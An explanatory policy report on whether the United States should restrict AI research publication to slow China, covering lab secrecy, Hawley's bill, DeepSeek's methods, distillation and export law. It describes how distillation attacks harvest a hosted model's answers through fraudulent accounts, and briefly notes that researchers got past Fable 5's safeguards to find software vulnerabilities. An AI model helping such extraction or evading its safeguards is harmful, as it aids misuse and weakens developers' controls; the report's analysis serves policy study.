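# Should the United States restrict publication of AI research to keep China from benefiting?

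## What US labs publish, what they withhold, and who wants a change

American universities and companies publish much of their artificial intelligence (AI) research online, where Chinese laboratories can read it as easily as anyone else. Some members of Congress want the government to restrict some of this publication, arguing that the United States is funding its rival's progress. Their case gained force in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Many researchers, universities and technology firms answer that the United States gains more from openness than China does, and that restrictions would drive talented people away.

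A publication control is any government rule or condition that stops or delays the public release of research, code or trained models. Arguments about these controls get muddled because "AI research" can mean several different things, and a rule that makes sense for one may be pointless for another. Also, the leading companies have already stopped publishing much of what a rival would most like to know, mostly for reasons of their own.

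### Four things a lab can share

A lab can share papers and code, model weights, access to a hosted model, and the know-how of its staff.

A paper describes a method and reports how well it worked, and code lets the reader run the method. To produce a working model, the reader also needs training data (trillions of words and word fragments for a leading system), engineers who can keep a long training run from failing, and compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). In *AI's Regulatory Future* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that researchers anywhere can replicate a result once it is online if they have the coding skills, compute and data.

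Meeting those conditions has become expensive. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, which a university could repeat. A few years later Meta, one of the richest software companies in the world, set out to match OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, working from OpenAI's published description. Meta used 992 high-end Nvidia chips. *OPT* (2022), its paper on the project, reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures over two months.

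Readers who learn from a paper which idea worked can skip testing the ones that failed. Experiments consume "the vast majority" of computing power at many leading developers, according to Mahmood's 2026 testimony to a House committee, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's design, they make up the working model. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without paying to train it, and with far fewer chips than training requires. The weights of an open-weight model are public for anyone to download, run and modify, even if its data and training code are not. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can reach it only through a hosted service. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's security chief, who once estimated that he spent almost half his time thinking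 about how to protect the file containing the weights.

Hosted access gives a rival only the model's answers, and the developer can log requests, refuse them or close the account. But a rival can collect answers in bulk and use them for distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American labs accuse Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale.

Know-how is what staff have learned but never written up, such as which data to mix or how to rescue a failing training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. Know-how spreads when people change jobs, and sometimes through theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft over more than two thousand pages of documents, some of them on how Google runs its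 AI data centres. Labs also use contracts to protect know-how. Google DeepMind has kept some departing staff from working in the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

### How the leading labs stopped publishing

Companies once had good commercial reasons to publish. Hadrien Pouget, also of Carnegie, told Welch and Schneider that papers built a firm's reputation and attracted talent at a time when few of the results could make money. Researchers also posted papers before peer review to establish that their results came first.

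OpenAI departed from open release early. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages until November. By then two young computer scientists from Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. With GPT-3, OpenAI published a long paper but withheld the weights and gradually gave users access.

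The major break from open publication came in March 2023, when OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become the more important one.

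Google DeepMind, Google's British-based lab, followed. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had complained in early 2023 of "freeloaders," including nation states he would not name, who read the field's papers without contributing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), reported tougher internal vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or findings that made Google's own Gemini model look bad. The wish to protect Gemini's image is unrelated to China. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

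Meta took the opposite approach for a while. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July it released Llama 2 free to nearly everyone, including businesses. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that giving models away costs Meta little because it does not depend on selling access to them. He added that closing the models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights anyway. A year later he wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta was also spending enormous sums to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so a business motive is at least as plausible.

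The labs withheld research to keep it from one another, and apart from the hint from Hassabis, they hardly mentioned China as a reason.

By late 2026 the secrecy covered evidence about the pace of research as well as its methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, obtained unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. According to the summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Outsiders cannot check most of the basis for that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company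 described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which covers US competitors such as OpenAI and Google as well as China's DeepSeek.

### What Congress has considered

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most sweeping proposal on 29 January 2025, just after R1 sent American technology stocks plummeting. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* gives his aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

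The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would have banned trade in AI technology and intellectual property with China in both directions, starting 180 days after enactment. Its definitions are broad, covering anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities and counting every copyrighted work as intellectual property. That includes research papers, and the bill has no exemption for published ones. It would also have barred Americans from joint AI research with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, and from intentionally transferring "information relating to research" directly to China or to any of those bodies. Senator Josh Hawley's office summarised the research ban as one on American companies, but the bill's definition of a "United States person" also includes universities, citizens and permanent residents.

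An American professor who emailed a draft to a co-author at a university in Beijing would plainly have broken this law. It is less clear whether posting the same draft on a public website would have broken it, because the bill never defines "directly" and leaves the detail to regulations from the Commerce Department and the Attorney General.

Under the bill, an organisation that committed a research offence would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Both would forfeit federal contracts and grants and lose eligibility for federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue for triple damages. The bill would add the research offences to the list of aggravated felonies in immigration law, which can lead to deportation. Anyone who wilfully broke the import and export ban would face the criminal penalties of existing export-control law,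 which include up to 20 years in prison.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it remains, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Within two weeks of the bill's introduction, Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that it could damage the American technical dominance it was meant to protect.

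Hearings on China have mostly dealt with leaks other than published research. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI for years, and she linked those briefings to Chinese military work with Llama. Meta called her testimony false. The hearing touched on open weights, but her main accusation concerned Meta's private dealings with Chinese officials.

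A year later the House Select Committee on China heard from Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Mahmood described a state-backed campaign of distillation through fraudulent accounts, and the theft of trade secrets and model weights. He also warned that China could sabotage the data used to train American models. About 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and Mahmood argued that Chinese law leaves the Chinese nationals among them little choice but to help China's intelligence services. The labs already keep the secrets and weights he described to themselves, so a publication control would not protect them.

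### What the companies ask for, and what they would gain

OpenAI has invoked China in its arguments for years. Its 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan opened by describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs through distillation (Taipei Times, 2026). Both documents concern Chinese competition and access to hosted models.

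OpenAI's position on open weights is less clear. It released two open-weight models in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), dated 22 July, described it as siding with Anthropic against researchers and start-ups who want broad access. Within days OpenAI had signed an industry letter defending open weights, as had Google and Meta. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the last big closed-model company that had not signed.

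Amodei answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that a ban would not prevent this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives directly to the army. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because a developer can neither monitor them nor take them back, but he argued that barring American businesses from using them would not stop a terrorist.

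He asked the United States to do three other things: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Although he is the strongest corporate advocate for slowing China, he is not asking the government to restrict publication of research.

Each of these positions financially benefits someone. Closed labs lose customers to free models, so scrutiny of open weights helps them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei denies wanting protection from competition, and his rejection of a ban supports his denial. Still, chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and action on distillation would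 protect its product.

The other camp also has its own interests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells more chips when more people can run capable models. Replit builds its coding service on other companies' models and wants them cheap. She suggests that OpenAI may simply dislike the precedent of Washington deciding which models a company can offer, weeks after the government in effect forced two Anthropic models off the market.

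### The disagreement among safety researchers

People whose main worry is that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass harm disagree about secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's safety team, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American labs were practically handing their key algorithms to China. In his view, a healthy lead gives a country time for safety, because it can stop and fix a dangerous system if its rival is months behind, but not if the two are level.

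Others think countries should share knowledge of how to contain AI's dangers because those dangers cross borders. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus*, which researchers from the United States and China helped write, set out safety problems on which competitors have reason to cooperate. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, published the same year, Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety work rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities or exposing sensitive information. They judged shared protocols to be among the better candidates, along with methods for verifying what the other side is doing.

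Amodei wants China kept behind, but he concedes in the Anthropic post that testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because China has an interest in it too.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can separate safety research from research that makes models better. The record so far suggests that this is hard. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train a system from human judgements of its behaviour, as a step towards AI that does what people want. Labs later used the same technique to turn raw language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT, and Chinese labs could read the paper on the day it appeared.

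## How much Chinese labs gain from American papers, models and outputs

Chinese labs use American AI work all the time. It is harder to establish whether they still need it, and the answer is quite different for papers, downloadable weights and the outputs of hosted models.

### Papers and code

Much of the public research on how China gathers foreign science comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET counts about 100,000 people in China who collect and analyse foreign science and technology from open sources, in a system whose founding statutes date from 1958. They cover every field, so the number doesn't show how much effort goes into AI.

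Hannas and Chang (2019), in *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, found that Chinese institutions gain access to foreign AI technology through conferences, joint laboratories, recruitment programmes, co-written papers and research offices in Silicon Valley. They judged that the main practices are legal. They thought early access was critical in AI because its algorithms are so abstract. They also thought China works harder than other countries to cut the cost and risk of innovation by using research done elsewhere.

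That partly supports the free-riding claim. But Hannas and Chang also thought China's reputation as a copycat was overstated, and they list routes of transfer without measuring how much China gains through each. Their five recommendations include closer monitoring of Chinese science and more immigration of AI specialists, but not publishing less. Hannas, a former CIA officer, warned a House subcommittee in 2023 that China can "beg, borrow and steal" what it needs, but added that his team had come to "greatly admire" its home-grown AI work (*Managing the Dual Challenges of Chinese Technology Appropriation*). He also told Newsweek that China takes what it needs from abroad "to fill in the gaps" (quoted in CSET's *Pentagon Faces Questions for Funding Top Chinese AI Scientist*).

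DeepSeek's papers show what some of those gaps were. The company published unusually full accounts of V3, a general model from December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. The table lists the main ingredients described in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), with the employers of the people who first published each ingredient.

| Ingredient | Published starting point | What DeepSeek did with it |
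|---|---|---|
| Basic network | Transformer (Google) | Added a way to compress the memory the model keeps while writing |
| Splitting the network into "experts" | GShard (Google) | Used smaller experts and a new way to share work among them |
| Tracking word order | Rotary embeddings (Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen) | Adapted them to the compressed memory |
| Predicting several words ahead | Multi-token prediction (Meta's Paris lab) | Predicted the words in sequence instead of in parallel |
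| Handling long inputs | YaRN (Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva) | Used it much as published |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Nvidia, Microsoft, Baidu's Silicon Valley lab | Went down to 8-bit numbers, rescaled in small blocks |
| Scheduling work across chips | Zero Bubble (Sea AI Lab, Singapore) | Wrote its own scheduler, DualPipe |
| Learning by trial and error | PPO (OpenAI) | Invented a cheaper method, GRPO |
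| Generating practice answers | vLLM (University of California, Berkeley) | Used the code in its training system |

DeepSeek started mostly from American methods and changed most of the ones it took. For example, its V3 model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. That takes only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which saves a great deal of compute. Google researchers had published the idea years earlier, along with its main difficulty, which is that the model tends to overuse a few experts. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but this can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable score that affects how often it is chosen, lowering the score if the expert was overused and raising it if underused.

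GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, matters more for R1. In OpenAI's older method, PPO, the lab trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will score. The main model then learns from answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does away with the second network. The model answers the same question 16 times, a program marks each answer, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

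A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. With this method, called GRPO, DeepSeek raised an experimental model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American school mathematics competition. In a test on a smaller model, OpenAI's published method, PPO, came close to GRPO when carefully tuned. So DeepSeek could probably have got similar results with PPO, at a higher cost.

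DeepSeek certainly needed the older American papers. It could not have built V3 without the transformer, but that paper has been public since 2017 and no new rule can withdraw it. The American work in the table that appeared after March 2023, when OpenAI stopped publishing the technical details of its models, was less essential: multi-token prediction, YaRN, vLLM and Microsoft's work on 8-bit training. If all four had stayed secret, DeepSeek would probably have lost some months of engineering time, but it would very likely still have built the model. Losing its 2,048 Nvidia chips would have set it back far more.

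R1 also suggests that secrecy may not keep a method safe. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Rivals could already tell from OpenAI's announcement that it was worth trying to train a model to reason at length through trial and error.

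American labs have since borrowed from DeepSeek in turn. In February 2025 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle replaced the PPO training algorithm with DeepSeek's GRPO in a new version of its Tülu model. That spring, Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on R1's answers and used GRPO for the largest. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that researchers at American companies work with Chinese models in their papers, though American patents rarely mention them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can also read DeepSeek's papers, but they no longer describe their own methods, so nobody outside those labs can tell how much they have borrowed.

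### Weights

Chinese developers relied heavily on Meta's Llama at first. In 2023 one group of Chinese researchers added 20,000 Chinese word fragments to Llama's vocabulary and trained it further on Chinese text, which costs much less than training a new model from scratch. Later that year outside developers noticed that Yi-34B, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, had almost exactly Llama's design, with two components renamed. 01.AI said it had trained the weights itself, and it restored the original names. DeepSeek's first language model also followed Llama's design closely. Yi and DeepSeek used only the design, which Meta had also described in a paper, whereas the Chinese-vocabulary project used Llama's trained weights, so a control on weights alone would have stopped only that project.

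Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool meant for gathering and processing intelligence and answering military questions. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. Meta replied that any such use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

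Both halves of that reply are fair, but the first is not very reassuring, because Meta's licence forbade military use and Meta had no way to enforce the ban. However, the researchers had trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount, and by the time their paper appeared in June 2024 they could have picked a Chinese model of similar size. The episode shows that the Chinese military tries out American weights, but it is weak evidence that the military depended on them.

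This dependence has since shrunk, at least in research. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model for research or studied one. Papers that relied on a single family of models show researchers' preferences most clearly, because the researchers had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 22.0% of these single-family papers used Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's mostly open-weight family, and 8.6% used Llama.

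The change is sharper at Chinese institutions. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that the share of such papers using Chinese open-weight models rose from 2.2% in 2023 to 37.1% in 2026, when open-weight models from everywhere else accounted for 15.0%. Nearly half the papers used closed models, a group that OpenAI's GPT dominates worldwide, so Chinese scientists have gone further in replacing American open-weight models than American hosted services. These figures are rough because most of the 2026 Qwen papers had no recorded country for their lead authors. They also describe what scientists use, and companies may build on different models. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese software developers still widely adopt American open models.

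### Outputs

To distil a stronger model, a lab assembles many questions in areas where its own model is weak, such as difficult mathematics or long coding jobs. It sends them to the stronger model and stores the answers and, where available, the reasoning. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model to reproduce the rest, so that its model learns the stronger one's way of working through a problem. The lab's model must already be decent, because a few million answers can't teach a network language and general knowledge from scratch.

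The gain from training on a stronger model's answers can be large. DeepSeek compared this method with trial-and-error training on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same mathematics competition. Trial-and-error training alone brought the model to 47%, while training on R1's answers brought it to nearly 73% with far less compute. DeepSeek's researchers cautioned that getting beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

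OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025, days after R1 appeared, that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. It did not publish that evidence, but it repeated the charge to Congress a year later. DeepSeek has denied only part of this. Guo and colleagues write that V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. They say they did not deliberately add OpenAI's output in the last phase of that training. During Nature's review of the R1 paper, they told referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was less of it to copy. Outsiders still cannot determine who is right.

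Anthropic has given much more detail. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and over 13 million to MiniMax. The case against MiniMax is the most persuasive. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected its requests to it within 24 hours.

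Anthropic later reported larger numbers, attributing to Alibaba 151 million exchanges with Claude from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic now accuses seven Chinese labs of distillation attacks on Claude, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* reported in September 2026.

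If Anthropic has traced the accounts correctly, Chinese firms collected Claude's answers on a vast scale, but these figures do not measure how much better the firms' models became. Anthropic can see the requests but not the training that followed. The totals may also sound larger than they are, because a single coding job can take dozens of exchanges.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, which named six firms and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also stated that DeepSeek had used distillation to train both V3 and R1, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own account. Their view deserves weight because they have intelligence that outsiders lack.

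The word "core" needs qualifying, because the agencies put the total taken from American models at billions of word fragments, while V3 alone trained on 14.8 trillion. Distillation therefore cannot have supplied most of the training data, but it could have supplied much of the data for the final stage, where a modest number of very good examples has a large effect.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). They have a point, since Anthropic calls the technique legitimate in the same post that accuses the three firms, and American labs routinely distil their own models. But the accusation is about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the Chinese defence does not address. Reuters also quoted an unnamed American official who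 said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A ban on publication would not stop distillation, because the answers distillers collect come from a hosted service that sells them to customers. Preventing it falls to the company that runs the service. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, notes that abuse is hard to spot because honest users make the same kinds of request. Even so, Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the reasoning a distiller could extract by 90 to 99%, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The company admitted that the defences cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate users. It also asked other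 providers to follow, since distillers can move to a less protected model.

A publication ban would not stop the theft of weights either. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the supply chain. They defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and concluded that reaching it would take years of much heavier investment. A lab could still publish its research while following their advice, which includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hardening the software through which staff use them.

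### The lag

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The estimate leaves out anything American labs have built but not released, so the true gap between the labs may be larger.

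Even allowing for that, a three-month lag is short. By then, American labs had been withholding their main methods for more than three and a half years. If Chinese labs had depended on those labs' papers, they should have fallen further behind. But this was only a partial test, because American universities, Nvidia and others kept publishing, and the Chinese labs might have caught up completely with full access to OpenAI's methods. The short lag makes it hard to argue that China keeps up because of the leading labs' papers, but it is much weaker evidence that American research as a whole no longer matters.

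Something else must be keeping the gap short, and distillation is an obvious candidate. It would explain why Chinese models trail each American release by the time it takes to collect answers and train on them. But labs cannot learn how to build a network cheaply from a model's answers, and that is where DeepSeek was most inventive, so that part must have come from Chinese research. Chinese labs also now learn from one another. Moonshot based Kimi K2, released in 2025, on V3's design, with some changes.

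Limited access to chips is probably a better explanation for why Chinese labs still lag than for why the lag is short. American export controls limited which chips Chinese labs could buy, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had altered to comply with them. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards saving compute after the October 2022 controls, which suggests but does not prove that the controls caused the shift. Researchers who return from American labs may also bring know-how that no paper contains, but nobody has measured how much.

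The lag is also longer in some fields. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. This is possibly because American labs make their models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves less to distil. Developers may also tune their models to popular general benchmarks, so the three-month figure understates their lag. Anthropic's October defences should provide a better test of whether distillation keeps Chinese models close. If it does, and other American providers also tighten their defences, the lag should lengthen during 2027.

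## What US law can stop from being published

American export law gives the government a good deal of power over AI research that a company keeps secret, but almost none over published research. A policy meant to keep American papers from China would need power over published research, and the courts would make it hard for the government to get it.

### How the export rules treat research

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which civilian goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses need an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them.

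Under the Export Administration Regulations, sending an item out of the United States is an export, and so is emailing a file abroad. Giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item that the regulations cover.

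A deemed export requires a release, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines as letting a foreign person inspect something in a way that reveals technology, or passing technology on in speech or writing. For example, a researcher releases training code by showing it to a Chinese colleague, but not by walking her past the computer that runs it.

None of this applies to information outside the EAR, which generally includes published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software is published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers manuscripts intended for publication, including drafts sent to "domestic or foreign co-authors". So a professor may email such a draft to a co-author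 in Beijing, though Hawley's bill would have made this an offence.

Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempts the results of fundamental research even before they are published, as long as the researchers intend to publish them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR.

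The US government has the most legal power over labs that are already keeping their methods from China. Suppose two labs discover the same way to halve the cost of training, and one posts it online while the other keeps it as a trade secret. Every lab in China may use the posted method, but the Commerce Department can require a licence before the second lab shares its secret with a foreigner.

Most information subject to the EAR can be exported without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes being subject to the rules from needing a licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and anything not on it usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or is meant for a forbidden use such as military intelligence.

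Commerce can also amend the exclusions, because they are its own regulations. It has already made exceptions to section 734.7 for some encryption software and for computer files that machines can use to make a gun. It could try to add one for AI, but authors would challenge that exception in court.

### Four cases

If a university team posts a paper with its code, section 734.8 protects the work from export controls while it is under way, and section 734.7 protects it once it is online, so a Chinese student can take part throughout. The team could lose the section 734.8 protection by letting a sponsor veto publication, though the sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information. Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns its researchers that this protection does not automatically extend to proprietary material a company lends them.

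When an engineer at a closed lab shows an unpublished training method to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, that is a deemed export to China if the method counts as technology. The export probably needs no licence today, because the control list has no general entry for AI training methods, but Commerce could add one. If the lab published the method, people in China could read it without anyone needing a licence.

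A company that puts a model's weights on a public website has published them under section 734.7, and Commerce has treated such weights as published. But Meta probably had not published the weights of its first Llama model in this sense when it gave them only to approved researchers. Any restriction would have to come before release, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

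A hosted model is the hardest case because users abroad never receive the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American software over the internet. He says this is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend the controls to remote access. Some of a model's answers might already count as controlled technology, for example if they explained how to build a controlled device.

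### Three attempts to reach further

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told the executive branch to identify and control "emerging" technologies essential to national security. That November, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on 14 fields. One was AI, under which it listed subjects as broad as deep learning, computer vision and speech processing.

Technology firms objected that these were ordinary parts of their business, that foreign competitors already had them, and that controls imposed only by the United States would send research and sales abroad. Universities worried that they would need licences to teach or employ foreign graduate students, and asked for narrow definitions. Both groups wanted fundamental research to stay exempt. The bureau had already said it did not seek to bring such research under the EAR, so even a very broad rule would not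 have restricted most academic papers. No general AI control followed, but in January 2020 the bureau did control one narrow product, software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

In its last week, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could get exceptions, but elsewhere the bureau would normally refuse a licence.

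This threshold was high. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per word fragment. For DeepSeek's V3, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3 used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of compute, yet it was good enough to be the base for R1. The bureau acknowledged that compute was only a proxy for capability.

The rule exempted published weights of any size. The bureau judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now", and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. A developer could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights for anyone to download. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model. Chinese open-weight models now follow closed models so closely that this exemption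 would have freed many closed models from the requirement within months of their release.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It would not have restricted papers or hosted access to models.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted hosted access directly, ordering Anthropic to keep its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign staff. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had exempted foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

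Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cites anonymous sources on a possible fear that a China-linked group would gain access to Mythos.

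Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public comment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, but it applied to all foreigners and named no such use. It also treated access to Fable as a release of technology, although users never see the model's weights or source code and Commerce had explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology does not reveal it.

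Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can similarly, with effort, work out a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. The essay accepts that giving foreign employees direct use of the weights is probably a release, so that part of the order had a stronger legal basis.

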